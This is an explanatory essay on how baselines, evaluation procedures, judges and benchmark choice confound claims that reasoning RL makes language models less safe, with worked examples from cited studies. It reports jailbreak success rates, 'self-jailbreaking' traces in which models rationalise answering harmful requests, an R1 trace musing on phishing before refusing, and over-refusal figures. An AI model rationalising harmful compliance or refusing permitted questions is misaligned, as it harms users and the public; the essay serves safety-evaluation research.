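# Measurement confounds in claims that reasoning RL makes language models less safe

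## What does it mean to say that reasoning RL made a model less safe?

Reasoning RL is reinforcement learning that rewards a language model for correct answers to tasks such as mathematics and code, usually after the model has written out a chain of reasoning. It spread quickly after the release of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025. Safety researchers soon began to check whether such models still refused harmful requests, such as those for malware or a phishing campaign. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested R1 within weeks of its release. R1 responded safely more often than DeepSeek's non-reasoning model V3 on a broad benchmark of policy violations (51.6% of prompts against 38.8%), but less often on requests for help with cyberattacks (7.4% against 14.6%).

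The evidence is still mixed. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, argue that turning an instruction-following model into a reasoning model erodes trained behaviour such as refusal. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that RL with automatically checked rewards leaves refusal intact. Each claim is based on the difference between two models' rates of harmful answers, and two such differences can conflict simply because they were calculated from different inputs, even if both were reported honestly.

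### From base model to reasoning model

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document its whole training pipeline and publish the data and the saved model (the checkpoint) from every stage. The pipeline begins with a base model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. It then trains on another 100 billion tokens rich in math, code and general knowledge, with some instructions and worked reasoning mixed in. A base model continues text, so when given a harmful question it may answer, ramble or write more questions. It has had no dedicated training in refusal.

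Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect requests with good example responses, and training raises the probability of each token in the response, given the request and the tokens before it. Olmo 3 then goes through a form of preference training called direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training item pairs a better response with a worse one, and training shifts probability toward the better one. A model that has learned to follow instructions through these stages, and usually to refuse harmful ones, is called an instruct model.

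Refusal training mostly uses these same methods. The training data pairs harmful requests with a polite refusal, either as the example or as the preferred response. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) points out that safety training often also makes a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

Reasoning RL comes last. In its most common form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program takes the place of the example response. The model samples an answer to an algebra problem, the program compares it with the known solution and returns 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded text more probable. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this, scores each sampled answer against the other answers to the same prompt. If two of eight answers are correct, training pushes probability toward those two and away from the other six.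 If all eight are correct, nothing separates them and the prompt contributes no signal. Cho and colleagues write the goal of RLVR as maximizing

E[f(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where f is the 0-or-1 reward for answer y to problem x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a reference model, usually the one from which the run began. KL divergence measures how far the two models' output distributions lie apart, and β sets the price of drifting.

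When the training problems are all math, that objective includes no harmful requests. The KL term is averaged over the same math problems, so it doesn't directly constrain how the model responds to a request for malware. But the same weights produce both algebra and refusals, so training on math can change refusals as a side effect, though whether it does is disputed. Training for released models is often more complicated than the formula. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning branch of the Olmo 3 family, was also trained with RL on prompts that have no checkable answer, including general chat.

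The claim at issue concerns RL that rewards correct answers, not RL in general, because the effect on safety depends on the reward. *Beyond SFT* (2025) applied RL aimed at safety to two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and reported better safety scores than the untreated models and every other method in the comparison.

Two other ways of making a reasoning model often cause confusion. One is distillation, in which a model learns through SFT to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. Zhou and colleagues tested R1-70b, which is Llama 3.3 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It scored below the original Llama 3.3 on most of their safety tests, and they attributed the loss to fine-tuning. Llama itself never went through reasoning RL, so a safety loss in R1-70b is evidence about SFT on reasoning text. The other way is to skip SFT and apply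 RLVR directly to the base model, as Olmo 3 RL-Zero does. For a model trained with RL, the starting checkpoint is the exact saved model from which the RL run began, which is the base model for RL-Zero and the DPO checkpoint for Olmo 3 Think.

A finished reasoning model normally writes a reasoning trace between two thinking markers, then a final answer to the user. The two can differ sharply. When Zhou and colleagues asked R1 how to infiltrate the United Nations' networks, R1 discussed phishing emails and compromised vendors in its trace before noting that this was illegal, and its final answer was a one-line refusal. They also observed that models without a trace usually refuse at once, while R1's trace tends to determine whether it refuses.

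### How a safety evaluation produces a number

An evaluator starts with a list of harmful requests and wraps each in the model's chat template, the fixed text and tokens (including any system prompt) that surround a user's message. The model then generates one or more responses to each request. Reading thousands of responses by hand is expensive, so a judge, usually another language model or a trained classifier, labels each response harmful or safe. The unsafe rate is the share of responses that the judge labels harmful.

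In symbols, let M be the model and E the evaluation procedure, with n requests and K responses to each:

U(M; E) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ h(xᵢ, yᵢₖ)

Here h is 1 if the judge labels response yᵢₖ to request xᵢ harmful, and 0 otherwise. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate this way in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. For example, they gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct 1,200 requests from the AILuminate benchmark, took one response to each, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the responses. It labelled 129 of them unsafe, a rate of 10.8%.

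E covers the requests, the template, whether the model's thinking mode is on, the randomness of sampling, the limit on response length, which part of the text goes to the judge, and the judge and its instructions. Cho and colleagues used no system message, added a phrase that tells the model to think step by step, sampled with some randomness, and ran two judges, one with a yes-or-no verdict and one with a harm score from 0 to 4. Any of these choices can change the measured result even when the model's weights stay the same. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, Latif and colleagues report an unsafe rate of 12.3% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the rate for the same model is 28.2%.

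When requests are adversarial, meaning that someone has built them to get past refusals, researchers usually call the unsafe rate an attack success rate. The name covers two different quantities, because some studies measure success on a single try and others count a request as a success if any one of many attempts worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with 392 attempts per request, where a request that succeeds only 1% of the time on a single try succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

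"Safety" here means how a model responds to harmful requests. Some studies use the word differently, and the text says so where they do. Safety in this sense is one of six dimensions that Kini and colleagues audit, alongside toxicity, stereotyping, machine ethics, privacy and robustness to unfamiliar questions, and a model can get worse on stereotyping while it refuses exactly as before. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most studies of jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals) equate safety with refusal, and that other researchers increasingly question this. An unsafe rate also gives a vague harmful answer the same weight as a detailed one, so a model could become more dangerous while its unsafe rate stays the same. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at requests where both a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart had failed, the reasoning model's answers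 scored as more helpful to the person asking.

### The subtraction that isolates the RL

To say that reasoning RL made a model less safe is to say that the model would have been safer without the RL run. The model without the run exists, or did exist: it is the starting checkpoint. A causal claim therefore needs the difference

U(RL; E) − U(start; E)

with the same procedure E on both sides. Call it the RL contrast. A positive value means that the unsafe rate rose over the run. Everything that happened before the run, including all the earlier refusal training, is common to both models and drops out.

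Published differences often have another shape. A paper may take the unsafe rate of a reasoning model under procedure E and subtract the rate of some other well-known model, perhaps copied from that model's own report, where the evaluators used procedure E′. Adding and subtracting two terms splits such a difference exactly:

U(RL; E) − U(comparison; E′) =
[U(RL; E) − U(start; E)]
\+ [U(start; E) − U(comparison; E)]
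\+ [U(comparison; E) − U(comparison; E′)]

The top bracket is the RL contrast. The middle bracket is the comparison-model gap, the amount by which the starting checkpoint differed from the chosen comparison model before reasoning RL. The bottom bracket is the procedure gap, the difference between two scores given to the same unchanged model by two scoring procedures. The split is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any models.

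An example with invented numbers shows how much the result can vary with the comparison model and the evaluation procedure. Suppose a reasoning model has an unsafe rate of 24% under E, and its starting checkpoint has 21%. One team compares the reasoning model with a popular instruct model, which has a rate of 12% under E but 8% under E′, the procedure in its published report. Another team compares the reasoning model with a base model, which has a rate of 39% under E and 35% under E′.

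| Percentage points | Against the instruct model | Against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Published difference | 24 − 8 = +16 | 24 − 35 = −11 |
| RL contrast | 24 − 21 = +3 | 24 − 21 = +3 |
| Comparison-model gap | 21 − 12 = +9 | 21 − 39 = −18 |
| Procedure gap | 12 − 8 = +4 | 39 − 35 = +4 |

The RL run added three points to the rate of harmful answers in both cases, yet one team reports that reasoning RL tripled the rate and the other reports that it made the model much safer. A confound inflates a safety loss when it raises the published difference above the RL contrast, as both gaps do in the instruct column. It hides a loss when it lowers the difference below the RL contrast, and a large enough gap makes a real loss look like a gain, as in the base column. Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel, in which case a badly designed comparison gives the right answer by luck.

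The published difference may still be useful to someone choosing between two models to deploy, though ideally both would be tested under the same procedure. That person won't much care which training stage produced the difference, but the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning RL caused it.

The Olmo 3 checkpoints show the same thing with real models. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 7.6% for the final 7-billion-parameter Think model, compared with 39.0% for the base model and 3.9% for the final Instruct model. The Think model's RL stage started from a DPO checkpoint, and the unsafe rate fell slightly over that stage. By this measure, the Think model is much safer than the base model, somewhat less safe than the Instruct model and a little safer than the DPO checkpoint. Only the last comparison is about the RL stage. Latif and colleagues warn that the Think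 and Instruct branches differ in training data and objectives, and that their comparison does not isolate reasoning training.

A comparison with the right starting checkpoint can still use the wrong procedure. RL-Zero starts from the base model, so comparing it with the base model leaves no comparison-model gap. On SORRY-Bench, the RL-Zero version trained on math was 3.9 points safer than the base model, and the version trained on a general mix was 16.7 points less safe. But Latif and colleagues gave the base model a raw text-completion format and the later checkpoints their own chat templates, so an unknown part of both figures is a procedure gap.

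The split above measures the procedure gap on the comparison model and the RL contrast under E. Computing the RL contrast under E′ would be equally correct, but the answer could differ. Suppose E lets the models think before they answer and E′ does not, and that under E′ the invented reasoning model has a rate of 17% and its starting checkpoint 18%. The RL contrast is then +3 points with thinking and −1 without. RL can change behaviour in one mode and barely change it in another, so a claim that RL made a model less safe is incomplete without the procedure used to measure it.

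### When the judge errs differently on the two models

Even an RL contrast with the right checkpoint and an identical procedure can mislead, because the same judge may make different mistakes on the two models. Let a be the true share of harmful responses. Let TPR be the share of truly harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly labels harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that an evaluator should expect to observe:

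observed rate = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a)

In their example, two systems are equally unsafe, with a = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the evaluator observes 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because accuracy is the same on both systems.

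The same problem can arise if the system at 0.46 is a starting checkpoint and the one at 0.60 is the same model after RL. RL changes how a model writes, so we can't assume that a judge's error rates stay fixed across the run. With these numbers, the evaluator would report a 14-point safety loss even though the model helped with harmful requests just as often as before. If the error rates were swapped, the same run would appear to have made the model 14 points safer.

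## Which model should the RL-trained model be compared with?

Much of the evidence that people cite against reasoning RL comes from models that learned to reason by imitation. One reason is that imitation takes less computing. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT on worked reasoning as the route that needs the least, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that distilling a small model took a tenth of the GPU hours of the Qwen team's full process. Safety researchers test the models they can download, and many of the small ones are distilled. Model names can also confuse readers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, is a distilled Qwen model, not a version of R1. Papers also use "reasoning training" for both SFT and RL, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

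### What three papers on the safety cost of reasoning tested

Huang and colleagues begin by describing DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, but their experiment includes no RL run. The three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models they downloaded and tested, s1.1, LIMO and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, were all produced by SFT. Each model received 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails benchmark, and the benchmark's own moderation model labelled the answers. The unsafe rate was 16.7% for Qwen-32B-instruct, 29.5% for LIMO, 50.7% for the distilled Qwen and 60.4% for s1.1. The "tax" in the paper's title refers to a further finding that more SFT on 1,000 examples of refusal cut s1.1's unsafe rate to 0.8% but also reduced its average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks from 63.4% to 32.5%.

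Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, do include some RL-trained models. They study reasoning traces in which a model identifies a request as harmful and then gives an excuse for answering it, for example that a person asking how to steal credit card data is probably a security tester. On the 313 requests of the StrongReject benchmark, attack success rates were below 5% before reasoning training and between 60% and 95% after it. Such excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks. DeepSeek's distilled models and the s1.1 series were trained with SFT, UniReason and Nemotron with RL alone, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning with both. But Yong and Bach's explanation of the effect is also based mainly on an SFT model, s1.1-7B, whose internal activations on harmful requests were much further toward compliance than those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

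In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the models themselves, so the starting checkpoints are known. They fine-tuned eight instruction-trained models on math problems with written solutions. Training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, raised the unsafe rate on 300 harmful requests by about 5 points on average, with changes ranging from −0.4 points for OLMoE to +14.2 for Mixtral. They also built a control dataset from the same problems, in which the model only had to copy part of the question. Training on the control changed the unsafe rate by −0.05 points, compared with +5.27 for the reasoning version. This is good evidence that reasoning training can make models less safe, but the training was SFT, not RL.

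Yan and colleagues next had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the worked solutions to add or remove lazy habits, such as seeking quick confirmation or following only part of the instructions. The unsafe rate rose in all eight models after training on the lazy versions and fell in five after training on the cleaned ones. The effect therefore depended on the text the models were trained to imitate, which they hadn't written themselves. In RLVR, the model writes its own text and a program checks only the answer. RL might still reinforce lazy reasoning when it leads to the right answer, but this experiment didn't test that.

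| Paper | Evaluated model | Starting checkpoint | Does RL separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B-instruct for all three, by the paper's account | No, SFT |
| Yong and Bach | s1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No, SFT |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | Qwen and Llama models, exact versions unconfirmed | No, SFT |
| | Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Phi-4 family, exact version unconfirmed | Partly, SFT and RL |
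| | UniReason, Nemotron | Unconfirmed | Yes, RL only |
| | RStar-Coder | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Yan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi3.5-Mini, Phi3.5-MoE, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, OLMo2-1B and OLMoE, after fine-tuning | The same models before fine-tuning | No, SFT |
| | Four Qwen3 models with thinking on | The same weights with thinking off | No training at all |

UniReason and Nemotron are the only entries that could show an effect of RL alone, and interpreting their results depends on which models the two RL runs started from. This is harder to work out because Huang and colleagues and Yong and Bach both use "base model" for an instruct model. An attack success rate below 5% would be surprising for a base model in the usual sense. If UniReason and Nemotron started from instruct models with rates that low, attack success rose by at least 55 points during RL, which would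 be strong evidence that reasoning RL makes models less safe. If either started from a base model or a distilled one, much of the gap may have existed before RL.

The starting points in Huang and colleagues' experiment deserve the same caution, because they come from the paper's description of models that other people trained. If the distilled Qwen began from a base model, part of its 34-point gap would be due to a lack of refusal training, and the comparison wouldn't even isolate the effect of the SFT.

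### The audit by Kini and colleagues

Kini and colleagues sort reasoning models into three groups, labelled SFT, distillation and GRPO, and compare each model with a "matched" instruct model. Their most striking result is a fall in safety from 80% to 20%, where safety is the share of harmful prompts from the HADES dataset that a model refuses or answers safely. But according to the caption and the appendix, this test compared instruct models with distilled ones. It included no models from the GRPO group, and the appendix gives results for each model on the other five dimensions but not on safety. The audit therefore doesn't measure whether reasoning RL makes a model comply with harmful requests more often.

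Of the five other comparisons in the same chart, only the one for stereotyping uses the GRPO group. Those for toxicity, machine ethics, privacy and robustness to unfamiliar questions use the SFT group.

The three models listed in that group are DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and Qwen3-4B with thinking switched on, and Kini and colleagues describe all three as products of RL. But *Qwen3 Technical Report* states that only the flagship Qwen3 models went through the full four-stage process, while the lightweight ones learned from larger models by distillation. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) adds that the models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters got both their thinking and non-thinking modes through SFT and on-policy distillation from the flagships. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities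 toward those of the larger model. Any RL in the flagships' history therefore affected Qwen3-4B only through distillation, so the model belongs in the distillation group.

Kini and colleagues use the wrong baseline for Qwen3-4B. They compare it with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, whose suffix stands for July 2025. Qwen3-4B can't have started from that checkpoint, because the Qwen team had already described Qwen3-4B in May, so "matched" here means similar in family and size. The May report also predates Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, so it is unclear how the team trained that model.

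### Recomputing the difference for DeepScaleR

DeepScaleR is the group's best candidate for a real RL contrast. Kini and colleagues compare it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct but don't name the checkpoint its RL run started from. That checkpoint was probably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which the audit also tested, in its distillation group. DeepScaleR's toxicity scores are within 0.6 points of that model's under all three kinds of system prompt. Similar scores don't prove that DeepScaleR was trained from that model, and the last column below is valid only if it was.

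| Measure (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | Published difference | RL contrast, if the distilled model was the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected toxicity, neutral prompt | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 | +11.7 | +0.3 |
| Expected toxicity, prompt forbids toxic text | 10.5 | 18.0 | 18.5 | +8.0 | +0.6 |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral prompt | 16.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 | +27.0 | +4.0 |
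| Stereotyped responses, untargeted jailbreak | 6.0 | 25.0 | 22.8 | +16.8 | −2.2 |
| Ethics questions scored as refused | 0.0 | 49.8 | 46.4 | +46.4 | −3.4 |
| Personal data leaked after three examples of leaking | 96.3 | 40.0 | 50.5 | −45.8 | +10.5 |

On this reading, nearly all of the rise in toxicity and most of the rise in stereotyping came before the RL run. The run was substantial enough to raise accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 16.7% for the distilled model to 43.3% for DeepScaleR.

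The privacy row shows the opposite confound. DeepScaleR's leak rate for personal data is 10.5 points higher than the distilled model's, but far lower than the instruct model's. The published comparison with the instruct model would hide this increase and make GRPO look like an improvement, because distillation had already cut the leak rate by much more than RL raised it. The leak rate also rises by 6.5 points when the prompt contains no examples.

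Small differences call for caution. In the stereotyping table, every rate for an instruct or distilled model is a whole number, while DeepScaleR's rates have two decimals. The whole numbers may be rounded, or the models may have received different numbers of prompts. If a rate of 39% came from 100 responses, its standard error would be about 5 points, which is larger than the 4-point rise.

The distilled model's score also suggests another explanation for one of the audit's causal claims. Kini and colleagues found that DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview, a model trained on code, was about as toxic as DeepScaleR. They took this as a sign that GRPO-style training drives the increase, whatever the subject of the training problems. But with a neutral prompt, the distilled model scored 23.3%, close to DeepScaleR's 23.6% and DeepCoder's 23.9%. If both RL runs began from the distilled model, we would expect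 similar scores even if RL had no effect on toxicity.

Inheritance could also account for much of what the audit calls behavioural drift. Kini and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between each reasoning model and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. On the neutral toxicity prompts, it was 346 for DeepScaleR, in a row labelled "Instruct → GRPO", and 357 for the distilled model. The two models are therefore about equally far from the instruct model, but this doesn't show how far they are from each other. Measuring drift over the RL run would require the divergence between DeepScaleR and the model it was trained from, which Kini and colleagues did not report.

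Averaging over the GRPO-trained models makes one model's history look like a general effect of GRPO. Their average rate of stereotyped responses to neutral prompts is 14.4%, against 4.9% for the instruct models, but the individual rates are 43.04% for DeepScaleR, 0.00% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and 0.16% for DeepCoder-14B-Preview. If DeepScaleR already had its 43% rate before GRPO training, very little of the increase in the average can be attributed to GRPO. The jailbreak results are more consistent across models. All three exceed their baselines when the prompt encourages offensive language without naming a target group.

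Mismatched averages can also understate a difference. For toxicity, the audit compares the mean of three reasoning models (31.4%) with the mean of five instruct models (17.7%), a gap of 13.7 points. Two of those five, a 7B and a 14B model, have high scores that raise the instruct mean, but they have no counterpart in the GRPO group. Averaging each reasoning model's difference from its own listed baseline gives a gap of 21.7 points.

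### What counted as a refusal on the ethics questions

Kini and colleagues also report that the GRPO group refused 15.8% of harmless ethics questions, compared with 0.5% for instruct models. Again, DeepScaleR alone accounts for nearly all of the difference. It refused 46.4%, while Qwen3-4B with thinking on refused 0.7% and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 refused 0.2%.

These are probably not refusals in the ordinary sense. The test describes an action and asks the model to reply with exactly "wrong" or "not wrong". The appendix defines accuracy for this task but not refusal. For s1.1-1.5B, an SFT model, the refusal rate on short questions is 100% when the prompt contains no worked examples and 0% when it contains five. Five examples are unlikely to overcome a real objection to moral questions, but they would show the model the expected format. Most likely, the scoring counted any response without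 a recognisable verdict as a refusal. Format can't explain all the results, because the rate for s1.1-7B rose with examples, from 72.3% to 81.1%. A long trace that reached the length limit before giving a verdict would also be counted as a refusal, as would an actual refusal. Distinguishing between these explanations would require reading the responses.

The scoring also affects accuracy. DeepScaleR gave no verdict on 464 of the audit's 1,000 short questions (46.4%). Its reported accuracy of 72.01% matches 386 correct verdicts out of the other 536, so the calculation evidently leaves out questions without a verdict. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered all 1,000 and got 680 right. The published table therefore shows a 4-point gain in accuracy for DeepScaleR, although it gave 294 fewer correct verdicts. The same calculation for the distilled model gives 335 correct out of 502. If DeepScaleR was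 trained from that model, the whole drop in correct verdicts came before the RL run, which raised the number by 51.

### What the audit does establish

The measurements are still useful for comparing released models, for example when deciding whether to replace Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. In the audit, expected toxicity under system prompts that forbid toxic text was 5.0% for the instruct model and 24.7% for the thinking model. After three examples of declining to reveal personal data, the instruct model leaked none and the thinking model leaked it 34.6% of the time. Kini and colleagues scored final answers rather than traces, so users would see these differences. They also tested several kinds of behaviour that model reports usually omit.

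The results support the broad conclusion that nobody should assume a reasoning model behaves like the instruct model of the same size. They also support the advice to publish both sets of scores when releasing a reasoning model. But the direction of the change varies. With a neutral prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 16.9 points less toxic than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The results don't support ranking SFT, distillation and RL by the damage each does, because the groups contain different models with different histories, and at least one model is in the wrong group.

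### When the starting model has few refusals to lose

Using the true starting checkpoint removes the comparison-model gap, but the choice of start still limits what an RL run can reveal. Suppose the start refuses a share q of harmful requests, and the run removes a share λ of those refusals. If each lost refusal turns into a harmful answer and nothing else changes, the unsafe rate rises by

λ · q

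In an invented example, RL removes 30% of refusals from both an instruct model and a base model. The instruct model refused 90% of harmful requests before training, so its refusal rate falls by 27 points. The base model refused only 5%, so its rate falls by 1.5 points, or four or five responses in a test of 300. A researcher who tested only the base model could easily report that RL had no effect on safety, even though it removed the same share of refusals from both models. Statisticians call this a floor effect, in which a quantity that starts near its minimum has little room to fall.

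A distilled starting model can have the same problem. The distilled models in the audit averaged a safety score of 20% on HADES. With q = 0.2, the same run would raise the unsafe rate by only 6 points. So even if someone ran the missing safety test on DeepScaleR and its actual starting model, a small difference would be weak evidence of how the same RL would affect a model that still refuses harmful requests.

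The unsafe rate alone doesn't determine q. The Olmo 3 base model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench is 39.0%, but it didn't necessarily refuse the other 61% of requests, because a judge will usually label rambling as safe. If RL teaches the model to finish a coherent answer, it can turn harmless rambling into harmful help, and the unsafe rate rises even if the model refuses as many requests as before. Starting RL from a base model can therefore hide the erosion of refusals, and it can also make a gain in competence look like a loss of safety.

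To find out whether reasoning RL makes a model refuse harmful requests less often, researchers need to start from a model known to refuse them, and they should report its refusal rate alongside the change after RL. Runs from base models instead test whether RL makes those models more or less likely to give harmful help. Cho and colleagues average the two kinds of run, which can make any loss of refusals in the instruct models look smaller if the base models change little.

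## How far does the answer depend on the benchmark and on chance?

Even with the right starting checkpoint, a researcher's choice of harmful requests can determine whether the RL run seems to have made the model less safe. SORRY-Bench, one of the broader sets, has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). The categories cover hate speech, potentially inappropriate topics such as fake news and political persuasion, help with crime, and potentially unqualified advice on medicine, money or law. A single unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench therefore averages over requests involving insults, terrorism and medical advice.

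Other sets are narrower. AdvBench consists mostly of blunt harmful requests. The adversarial part of WildJailbreak contains harmful requests in the style of jailbreaks, which often hide what the user wants. FORTRESS contains expert-written adversarial requests about weapons, terrorism and serious crime. A model can do well on AdvBench by refusing whatever is obviously harmful, but with a disguised request it also has to infer what the user wants. On contested topics, people disagree about whether a model should refuse.

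Reasoning RL could easily affect these behaviours differently. Better reasoning might help a model see through a disguise, while practice at answering every question might make it more willing to write political propaganda. If a benchmark gives domain d a share w_d of its requests, the change in its overall unsafe rate is

ΔU = Σ w_d · ΔU_d

Suppose an RL run raises the unsafe rate by 10 points on contested topics and lowers it by 4 points on crime. A benchmark split evenly between the two shows the unsafe rate rising by 3 points, while one with 20% contested topics and 80% crime shows it falling by 1.2 points. Both results are correct. DeepSeek-R1's mixed results against V3 followed the same pattern.

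### Benchmarks that are too easy or too hard

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied whether reasoning traces help models decide when to refuse. They chose WildJailbreak and FORTRESS for their main tests because the standard sets were nearly saturated, with the safer models already scoring close to the best possible result. They also published unsafe rates on the standard sets, and some of those rates appear below.

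| Unsafe rate (%) | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| StrongREJECT | 30.1 | 17.3 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| HarmBench | 57.2 | 49.4 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| SORRY-Bench | 51.5 | 36.4 | 30.5 | 21.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.7 | 68.0 | 47.6 | 23.0 |
| FORTRESS | 91.2 | 88.7 | 51.1 | 44.9 |

The unsafe rate for Olmo-3-7B-Think ranges from 3.4% to 88.7% across benchmarks, so a model's rate means little unless the benchmark is named. The ranking of models can also change. Phi-4-Reasoning's unsafe rate was 3.9 points lower than GPT-OSS-20B's on HarmBench but 24.6 points higher on WildJailbreak. (The paper's text puts both models below 2% on AdvBench and StrongREJECT, which disagrees with its own table.) Rates can differ even on the same benchmark. Latif and colleagues measured 7.6% for Olmo-3-7B-Think on SORRY-Bench, against 36.4%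 here, probably in large part because the judges differed.

An unsafe rate near zero leaves no room for improvement. It does leave room for a loss, but a loss may not show up, because a model whose refusals have weakened somewhat may still refuse a blatant request. The calculation in the previous section assumed that RL removes the same share of refusals whatever the request. Suppose instead that RL triples the odds of a harmful answer, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a request that gets a harmful answer with probability p:

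| Unsafe rate before RL | After RL | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8% | +3.8 points |
| 50% | 75.0% | +25.0 points |
| 95% | 98.3% | +3.3 points |

The underlying shift is the same in each row, but it shows clearly only on the middle benchmark. A benchmark on which the starting model already fails 95% of the time is as insensitive as one on which it almost never fails. Qwen3-8B is close to that ceiling on FORTRESS, where its unsafe rate could rise by less than 9 points.

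Easy benchmarks can still detect a large loss of safety, as Yong and Bach's results on StrongReject show. An unchanged score on an easy benchmark is therefore good evidence against a large loss but weak evidence against a moderate one.

### The same training, with opposite results

The clearest case of a benchmark changing the conclusion comes from SFT. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four small instruct models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) on harmless data. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen.

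Vishnubhotla and colleagues used five datasets: GSM8K, Alpaca (general instructions), Science10k (science questions with reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). For each model and dataset pair, they tried four LoRA settings and tested the model after each of five passes through the data.

The safety test had 1,840 requests: the 440 from SORRY-Bench, 700 from the BeaverTails evaluation set, 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, and 500 in BeaverTails-Intent, a set the researchers built themselves. They had GPT-4o sort BeaverTails prompts by the user's apparent intent, then sampled from those it classed as harmful, such as a request for help poisoning a teacher. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

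After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a much lower unsafe rate than the original model on SORRY-Bench but a higher one on BeaverTails-Intent. The models, training and judge were the same in both comparisons, so the choice of requests alone determined whether training appeared to make the model safer or less safe. The training may have made the model less likely to help with SORRY-Bench's contested topics and advice but more likely to help with plainly malicious requests. Testing that explanation would require results for each category.

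The pooled unsafe rate depends on how many requests each set contributes, so pooling the sets doesn't settle the matter. The table shows this rate for the checkpoint with the best task accuracy in each case.

| Unsafe rate (%) | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| After GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| After Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
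| After ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| After BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in 5. It generally rose during the first one or two passes and then came back down, so a study that tested only an early checkpoint would usually have found more damage.

The two largest increases are misleading. Training on ARC teaches a model to reply with a single letter, and the Qwen models trained on it often replied to harmful requests that way too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. After training on BoolQ, Llama-8B answered "FALSE" to a user who claimed to have murdered a friend and asked for a guide to destroying the evidence, and Llama Guard labelled that answer unsafe too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge was labelling responses unsafe when the model was merely incapable.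 They recommend always reporting the perplexity of the responses, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model and rises when the text stops making sense.

The dependence on the benchmark should also apply to reasoning RL, since it comes from the requests and could affect any comparison between two models. The sizes of the changes, the recovery in later passes and the collapse into single letters are findings about SFT and may not carry over. The collapse happened because the example answers were single letters. It is less likely in RLVR, which usually rewards an answer that follows a long written solution, although an RL run can produce other kinds of broken text.

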